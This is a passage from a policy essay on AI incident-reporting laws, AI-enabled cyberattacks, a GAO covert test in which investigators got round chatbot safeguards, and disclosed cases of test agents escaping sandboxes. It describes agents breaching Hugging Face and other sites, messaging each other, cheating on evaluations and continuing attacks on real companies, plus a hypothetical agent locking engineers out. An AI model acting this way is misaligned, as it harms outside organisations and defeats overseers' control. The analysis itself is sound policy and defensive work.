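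The American equivalent is unfinished, and nobody has to report under it yet. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and left CISA to write the detailed rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024. It would have covered about 316,000 companies and other bodies, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The same article reports that CISA missed a September target before sending the final rule for White House review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

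Under the proposal, an operator would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise information or a computer system "without lawful authority". This wording fits intrusions better than harm caused by someone or something with permission to use the system. If an operator permits an AI agent to change a schedule and the change is disastrous, it is hard to say that the agent lacked authority.

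CISA's existing form has a similar emphasis. In November the agency expanded it to record details from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. That should help analysts compare intrusions, but an operator whose model simply misread a diagram would have little to enter in those fields.

### The duties compared

The table gives the main incident duties. CIRCIA's row describes the proposed rule, since the final text could differ.

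| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (developers) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (developers) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
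| New York RAISE Act (developers, from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (developers, from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
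| NIS2 (operators in critical sectors) | Significant incident | National cyber response team or supervisor | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after one month | Set nationally; the ceiling for essential operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| DORA (financial firms) | Major computer-related incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 hours after awareness; later reports follow | Set nationally |
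| CIRCIA (operators, not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No fixed fine; subpoena, then court enforcement |

The information on Illinois's penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but their fines for failing to report apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A small company with an unusually dangerous model would therefore face no fine under these provisions if it did not report.

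The state fines are small for large developers. For a serious breach, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe the EU $300 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, and California $1 million, or 0.01 per cent. The California fine might matter more as a public finding of wrongdoing than as a cost. New York also prohibits large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

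### A six-hour power cut

An invented case shows how the laws would work together. A grid operator uses an agent to schedule maintenance. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in February 2027, the agent takes two power lines out of service at once because it has wrongly treated them as unconnected. About 100,000 customers lose power until 3 p.m. The outage injures nobody and damages no equipment.

The developer found the same fault in its tests at 3 p.m. on the previous Friday. It doesn't know that this operator relies on the agent in this way, and it learns of the outage only when the operator calls at noon on Wednesday. In this example, CIRCIA's final rule is in force and matches the proposal.

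On Friday, 66 hours before the power fails, the developer has no incident to report under any of these laws. Nobody has lost power yet, and a scheduling error in a test isn't a critical safety incident. The EU's code requires an updated safety report if new evidence seriously undermines the developer's claim that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but this fault probably doesn't do that. The developer can therefore choose whether to warn anyone on Friday, when a warning would be most useful.

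In Europe, the grid operator must send its NIS2 early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by Thursday morning. A regulator would very likely regard six hours without power as severe disruption. A lawyer might question whether electricity is a service offered through "network and information systems", as the directive's definition of an incident requires, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that argument.

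A bank could report even earlier. If the power cut stops its payments and it classifies the incident as major at 11 a.m. on Monday, its first DORA report is due by 3 p.m. The bank would presumably blame the power company, since it would not know that a language model was involved.

The American operator also reports on Monday, but under an older rule. The Energy Department requires a disturbance report within six hours when more than 50,000 customers lose service for an hour or longer. The government would receive that report around the time power was restored. The report covers the loss of electricity, so it might never mention the model. CIRCIA probably wouldn't apply, since the operator had authorised the agent to schedule the work.

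| Duty | Who reports | Basic case | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department report | Grid operator | Monday, 3 p.m. | Fewer than 50,000 customers affected |
| NIS2 early warning | Grid operator | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | A much smaller disruption |
| CIRCIA | Grid operator | Probably never | An attacker controlled the agent: Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| EU code | Developer | Probably never | Irreversible disruption: Friday, noon |
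| New York and Illinois | Developer | Never | The model escaped control and someone was hurt: Saturday, noon |
| California | Developer | Never | The same: 15 days after Wednesday |
| DORA | Bank that lost service | Perhaps Monday, 3 p.m. | Backup power kept payments running |

The developer's duty to report under the European code depends on whether the outage counts as an "irreversible" disruption. If it does, the developer would have two days to report, starting at noon on Wednesday, when it learned that its model was involved. But the power is already back, so the developer can reasonably argue that the disruption was not irreversible. That argument would be much weaker if the outage had destroyed a transformer that took a year to replace.

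The state laws would require a report only if the accident had been different. Suppose the agent had locked engineers out of the system to protect its schedule, and a resident had been injured in the dark. That looks like a loss of control causing injury, although the statutes don't define "loss of control". The developer would have until Saturday noon to report to New York and Illinois, assuming Wednesday's call gave it enough evidence. It would have until Thursday two weeks later to report to California.

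The same accident can therefore produce several reports about the electricity outage without any of them describing the fault in the model. A second grid operator using the same agent would learn little from them. NIS2's final report is the most likely to reveal the model's fault because it should give a likely root cause, but it isn't due until more than a month after the outage. I would fix this by requiring the early warning to state whether an AI system was involved and, if the operator knows, which model and version.

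A company between the developer and the operator may not be covered by any of the AI laws. If a software firm built the scheduling agent on someone else's frontier model, the state laws don't cover that firm. The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for sellers of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity supply. Those duties don't apply yet, and software that schedules maintenance might not count as a safety component.

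### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's duties for frontier developers applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now penalise developers for ignoring those duties, demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the worst cases, have a model withdrawn from the market.

The Commission issued requests for information that same month. Such a request lets officials compare a developer's account with its internal records, and a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. A request doesn't establish that the developer broke the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The requests are therefore poor evidence of whether developers report incidents on time.

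Some of the EU's enforcement of operators' duties has been against governments. NIS2 is a directive, so each country has to write it into national law, and the deadline was October 2024. The next month, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to do this fully. In May 2025 it sent formal warnings to 19 that still hadn't finished. Because of these delays, power companies were not always bound under national law by the duties in the directive.

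From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents. New York's first annual report is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. California's summaries will include only incidents that officials have reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

A count of zero could mean that frontier models caused no serious harm, that companies failed to notice harm that did occur, or that the harm didn't meet a definition requiring death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe. Reports from employees would help to distinguish these cases. California forbids developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.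 The state's attorney general will publish a separate annual summary of the employee reports that reach the state.

### When operators run the model themselves

All these duties work less well when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. If the grid operator in the example had done so, the developer might never have learned about the outage.

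The developer still has legal duties. In the three states, making a frontier model available for others to use, copy or modify counts as deploying it. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, whose developers must also report serious incidents. However, neither the state laws nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models require a power company to contact the model's developer.

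Many open-weight models also fall outside the laws. California doesn't count a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is at maintenance planning. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but don't require it. The RAISE Act applies to a foreign developer whose frontier model operates in New York, but the state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets there.

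Responsibility becomes less clear when an operator changes the model. Suppose the power company trains a downloaded model further on its own maintenance records, and this introduces the fault. Under the state laws, the computing power used for both the original training and later modifications counts towards whether a model is a frontier model. But the laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person uses or intends to use, so the power company probably isn't one, because it used only a tiny part of the total. Similarly, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

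This is sensible to a point, because a hospital that adjusts a model to understand its abbreviations shouldn't have to write a plan for preventing biological attacks. But the original developer can't reasonably be held responsible for a fault that the hospital introduced, so there may be no developer to report an incident that the fault causes.

Operators' duties are the obvious fallback. NIS2 applies to the power company whether it rents a model, downloads one or schedules by hand. DORA similarly covers a bank that runs its own model, but the model could be missing from the bank's supplier register because a free download may involve no supplier contract. Any list of models that supervisors collect should therefore include downloaded ones, with the version and any changes the operator has made. The list matters more for downloaded models because a developer that doesn't host its model often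 doesn't know which customers to tell about a fix.

### Duplicate reports

Companies complain, with some reason, that they must report the same event to several authorities, in different forms and by different deadlines. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe in both the EU and the three states could owe reports to five bodies besides the police: the AI Office, the California and New York offices, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general.

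Operators may also have to report the same incident under several rules. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors with security clearance would still have to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours after CIRCIA takes effect. Companies listed on a stock exchange would still have four days to tell investors about a serious one. A listed power company with a defence contract could have to do both and also report to CISA and the Energy Department. In the first few days, the people who understand the incident are also the ones trying to fix it, so time they spend with lawyers takes them away from that work.

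*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the EU code and the American state laws don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Khan also cites CIRCIA as a warning, because officials still hadn't settled what a reportable incident was four years after Congress passed the law. Differing definitions create more work than duplicate forms do, because a company has to decide separately under each law whether it must report at all.

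Within the United States, though, the burden on developers looks manageable. New York, Illinois and California use nearly the same definition of a reportable event and ask for much the same facts: the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. A developer that has written the New York report could send most of it to the other two states the same day. Very few events qualify, so a developer may go years without having to report one.

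Lawmakers have also tried to reduce duplicate reporting. CIRCIA allows an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, DORA and several other EU laws.

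California, New York and Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as their own. Illinois must designate such rules, while the other two states can choose whether to. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois process also covers risk mitigation and audits. New York still requires its own copy of any incident report at the same time as the federal government receives one.

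Under these provisions, California and New York can designate federal guidance documents as well as laws. A developer that chooses to comply through a designated document but fails to follow it breaks state law, even if the guidance is voluntary at the federal level.

There are good reasons to keep some reporting channels separate. A cyber response team can hunt for an intruder in the grid operator's network, an energy regulator can arrange backup supplies, and the AI Office can ask whether the same model fault affects hospitals. Each needs somewhat different facts, and some need them sooner. A single form that satisfied all of them would be too long for an engineer to fill in during a blackout.

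Legal risk is another reason. Under CIRCIA's safe harbour, governments generally can't use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to take enforcement action against it, and litigants can't introduce the report as evidence. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records but offer no comparable protection. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports and is also the only official who can seek penalties, so a company's lawyers will write them more carefully than they would for an emergency team.

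The strongest reason for regulators to hear from both operators and developers is that they hold different records. In the grid case, a regulator that heard only from the operator would save a few hours of work but would never learn that the same fault had appeared in a test on Friday.

The better reform is to let each company file once through a shared portal and have governments distribute the report. Operators and developers would still report separately. The first version could be very short, giving the time, the service affected, the model and whether the danger continues, and officials could ask for the rest later. Some agencies would need the full report and others only a warning, so the portal would have to preserve any legal protection the original carried. The portal would also hold in one place the files that Anderljung and colleagues expected spies to want.

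## April to November 2026: AI-enabled attacks on essential services

The reporting laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover a company's own model or a failure in its own service. But an attacker can use AI against a water company that uses no AI itself, and a list of approved AI tools won't protect it. Supervisors had been asking firms about their own use of AI, as APRA did in its April letter, but in May 2026 they began asking whether firms could withstand AI-enabled attacks.

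On May 15 (Cooley, *Busy Week for AI*, 2026), soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*. They judged that frontier models could already do more in a cyberattack than a skilled practitioner, faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The lower cost matters because skilled criminals have limited time and tend to target victims with money. If a model does most of the work, they may find it worthwhile to attack a small water company too.

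Attackers were already using AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned in September that they were automating intrusions and exploiting missing updates, weak authentication and badly configured systems. The National Law Review describes two cases that became public in July. In one, an AI agent combined several software weaknesses to carry out a ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks a victim's systems and demands money. In the other, a lone attacker used AI to extort a large company in under 72 hours, work that would once have taken weeks. The 72-hour figure comes from an incident-response firm, and neither account identifies the victim as a provider of essential services. The best public evidence about the danger to power and water companies comes from tests.

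### Attacks on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

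An attack on a company requires many such skills in sequence, so the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

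By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one test in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in three, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of two for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* puts the number of steps in the attack at seven. The earlier version of Mythos got stuck in the IT part of the simulation, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Such improvements are a reason to repeat tests after a model's launch.

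Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about one time in four. The jump from three to six could be partly luck, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests it was also more capable.

The simulated attack is easier than a real one. The model starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in. Nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. If real defenders had only a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each of its 32 steps, an attacker that would otherwise complete them all would succeed about 19 per cent of the time. A model that finished six of ten undefended attacks would finish about 12 per cent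 of defended ones. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests may also understate what the models could do for an attacker with a larger budget, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit. In July, however, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*), so some completions may overstate the models' hacking skill.

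The trend is easier to trust than any single score. The institute also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the faster rate would make the tasks nearly six times as long, rather than almost three times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. But only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests had become too short to measure it properly.

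The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off people who misuse it the way Anthropic can with Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well as a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and one nearly seven months old on network attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A full-length attempt at a network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

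If the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, an open model would have matched the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute warned against assuming this, since open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A joint British and American assessment in July found that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models. Even so, a defender planning for next year should expect attackers to have models without safeguards that are nearly as capable as this year's best.

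### The exposure window

A software weakness becomes much more dangerous once an attacker has a working exploit, meaning code that uses the weakness to break in. The danger to a particular system falls once its operator installs a fix. The exposure window is the number of days from when the exploit appears to when the operator installs the fix, or zero if the fix comes first.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If an exploit appears on day 5, the faster fix leaves systems exposed for three days instead of 45.

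| When a working exploit appears | Exposure with a 50-day repair | Exposure with an 8-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the operator finds the weakness | 60 days | 18 days |
| Day 1 | 49 days | 7 days |
| Day 5 | 45 days | 3 days |
| Day 20 | 30 days | None |

AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. If the exploit is ready on day 5 instead of day 20, a slow operator that takes 50 days to make the repair is exposed for 45 days instead of 30, and a fast operator that takes eight days is exposed for three days instead of none. The last few days of delay also matter more, because the fast operator could avoid this exposure by cutting its repair time to four days.

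A fall to eight days can still hide a serious problem if the figure is an average. Suppose an agency fixes nine weaknesses in two days each but takes 62 days to fix the tenth, perhaps because it is in an old payments system. The average is eight days, but if exploits appear on day 5, the tenth weakness stays open to attack for another 57 days. An attacker needs only that one, so supervisors should ask about the slowest repairs to important systems as well as the average.

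Finding weaknesses faster can also lengthen the wait for repairs. Suppose a bank's engineers can fix 20 weaknesses a week and its old tools find 15. If a new model finds 30, the queue grows by ten a week. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting, and a newly found weakness takes five weeks to reach the front. The weaknesses existed before the model found them, so the bank is no worse off for knowing about them. But its engineers now have to decide which to fix first, and a mistake could leave the most dangerous one near the back of the queue.

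Financial firms told the FCA that models were finding weaknesses faster than staff could respond (*Frontier AI cyber resilience*, 2026). Experts rejected many of the findings, but the real ones still put pressure on the people who had to write, test and install the fixes. Models can also combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal employees' usernames, another might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third might let any employee's account open payment records. An engineer who ordered fixes only by each flaw's severity rating could leave all three until last.

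A hurried update can stop the service it was meant to protect. A bank can often test an update overnight, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller. Until then, its operators can reduce the risk by disconnecting the controller from other networks or restricting who can access it.

### What supervisors asked for

The main supervisory statements in Britain and Australia created no new legal duties. They told firms to apply existing rules to faster attacks.

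In their May 15 statement, the British authorities said boards should understand the risks, and firms should take account of systems that suppliers no longer support when deciding what to spend. They also said firms should track outside software, including open-source components, be ready to fix weaknesses on a large scale, and consider automated defences. According to a footnote, the statement reinforces existing messages and does not introduce new expectations.

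On September 2 the FCA published its review of how firms were using and preparing for these models, and the Bank of England published a companion article. Neither set new rules or expectations, according to Mondaq (2026). The Bank's article is about the "harness", meaning the tools, data and controls that a firm puts around a model. A model finds more real weaknesses if it can read a firm's source code and security plans, but an intruder who took over the harness could use the same information against the firm, so each firm has to decide how much to let the model see.

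In Australia, ASIC wrote to licensed firms and their directors on May 8, calling for urgent improvements in cyber defences. APRA and ASIC then jointly published a report on their industry roundtables. According to Mondaq, they wanted boards to decide before a crisis who can shut down a system and what to restore first. They also wanted firms to share warnings promptly, a lesson from a coordinated attack on pension funds in April 2025. These requests are based on existing licence conditions, APRA's standards and directors' duties. Recent enforcement cases against FIIG Securities and Bendigo and Adelaide Bank suggest that regulators are willing to enforce such obligations.

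A regulator's statement can change what a firm must do even if it introduces no new rule. If the law requires "adequate" controls, what counts as adequate depends partly on the threat. A bank that takes 50 days to fix serious weaknesses might have satisfied its supervisor in 2024 but not in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) warns firms to expect stricter assessment of this kind and advises them to record why they have or haven't adopted automated defences.

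This approach is quick, and it avoids a detailed rule that next year's models would make obsolete. But a firm has no clear way to know how quickly it must act, and may find out only in an enforcement case. Supervisors could give examples, such as how many days a bank may leave an internet-facing payments system without a fix after an exploit appears. They could change these examples more easily than the law.

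Long lists of advice are less useful to small operators. The United States and its allies issued guidance in May with 122 recommended practices and 18 prerequisites, according to The National Law Review. A follow-up in June had five areas for action, which a water company with two IT staff could at least start on: reducing the ways into the network, installing fixes faster, dealing with old systems, controlling who has access, and preparing for incidents.

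### The order and the directive of June 2026

The American government wanted to see new models before attackers could use them. President Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other partners get them. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes this access as voluntary, though the National Law Review calls it a "requirement". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any power to create licences or approvals for developing or distributing models.

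The value of 30 days' notice depends on how quickly operators can act. Suppose government testers use a new model to find a weakness on the first day and can warn operators immediately. An operator that installs a fix in eight days is protected 22 days before the developer's other partners get the model, while one that takes 50 days is unprotected for 20 days after they get it. These partners aren't necessarily attackers, and public release may come later still. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can give less.

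The order is also meant to get the findings to operators. According to Wilson Sonsini, it directs the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for weaknesses and the distribution of fixes. CISA must issue instructions to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, but these bind federal agencies, not power or water companies.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter covering its Mythos and Fable models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring them, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the step unprecedented. The June 2 order hadn't created a licensing system, but export law let the government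 require a licence anyway.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the order. An online service may know where a customer logs in but not the customer's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality.

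The government didn't publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. Anthropic said officials had given it no specific details of their security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

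If officials had learned of a serious danger, it was reasonable to act quickly, since early warnings do little good if a government can't respond to them. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the danger justified the response. The secrecy could also make developers less willing to share bad news about their models, as could the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A public explanation that left out technical details would have eased both problems.

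The suspension was also a failure of a common dependency, though a government letter caused it rather than a software fault. Every company that used either model to check its software lost access at the same time. A firm's plan for losing a supplier should cover legal orders as well as blackouts and bad updates.

The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. By October 12, Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Without that access, British officials would have had to rely more on developers' own results to warn hospitals and banks.

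### The covert test

AI can also help someone plan a physical attack without any hacking. On November 18, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four chatbots: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to an imagined bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an imagined attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage.

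The investigators ran the test in spring 2026 without telling the developers. Safeguards on all four platforms blocked some of their attempts, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got round them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its methods and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which results.

The number of refusals was a poor guide to safety. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Investigators still got what they wanted. A developer that reported only its refusal rate to a regulator would leave out whether a persistent user eventually succeeds, which is the most important result.

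GAO called the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO's investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and they didn't test every instruction. A written plan doesn't show that its reader could obtain the materials, follow the steps correctly or avoid the police.

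GAO's test also doesn't show how much the chatbot helped. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured what the same people could have found without AI, which is a serious gap under Anderljung and colleagues' test of added risk. GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. A better test would include a group with only a search engine, and have experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

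The test shows that people with some skill can get round the safeguards. If the investigators had only an even chance with each chatbot, they would have succeeded with all four about 6 per cent of the time. GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products. OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 responses, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. OpenAI ran that check itself, so it is weaker evidence than another covert test would be.

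Two developers removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake. A third suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Suspending an account after an attack has been planned does little good unless the developer also tells the police. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, wants developers to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such a rule would need a high threshold, because novelists, students and security engineers also ask about attacks.

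### Who gains more

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own source code, which an outside attacker usually can't see, and some get the best closed models months before comparable open ones appear. In a series of British government exercises, staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then fixed. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise on the institute's own cloud systems.

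Attackers have the easier task, though. If a model suggests 100 weaknesses and ten are real, an attacker can try them all and needs only one that works. The defender has to identify all ten and fix them without breaking the service, which may require internal approval and a planned outage. There is no reliable public count of attacks that AI has caused or prevented, so nobody can say which side has gained more.

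The balance probably differs between operators. A large bank with good engineers may benefit overall, because it can fix the flaws a model finds before most attackers can exploit them. A small utility may receive the same findings but lack the staff to check them. The bank is still at risk if it depends on a small supplier that also lacks staff, and Mondaq's account of the September publications notes that some suppliers have fewer engineers than the firms they serve.

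The NSA's advice offers some reassurance because the defences it recommends against AI-assisted attacks are mostly familiar: keeping an inventory of the network, installing updates, and requiring more than a password to log in. These measures don't stop every attack, but they remove weaknesses that automated tools can easily exploit. A regulator's warning will prevent few attacks on operators that lack the staff to do even this, unless they also get engineers who can install the fix.

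## April to October 2026: AI agents that acted on outside systems

GAO's investigators had to work to get harmful answers out of chatbots. Between July and October 2026, however, developers disclosed cases in which their own agents had acted on other organisations' computer systems without anyone telling them to. Most of this happened in tests. The organisations affected included a software platform, several companies, a police department and government agencies.

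### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, without the safeguards it puts on commercial products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access on July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help with their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into its production systems.

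The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a working product. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

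Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is useful to people studying the model, but it saved Hugging Face little work, because the company still had to replace stolen credentials and find out what the agents had copied.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to discover on July 20 that the company's models were behind the breach. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

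OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. After another alarm on July 5, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, closed the routes it knew about, warned the software's maker and resumed testing on July 7. The agents found another way out a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

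Outsiders have since found more cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made close to 30 edits to help each other with tasks. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI also disclosed unintended contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also reports that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents presumed to be OpenAI's.

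OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the breach, but limited their review to events between July 7 and 13, as Fortune (2026) reported. The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest dated from April and had been in Anthropic's records for roughly three months before the company found it. This supports the argument that developers should share incidents with each other.

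In all three cases, the agents had to find a piece of secret information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
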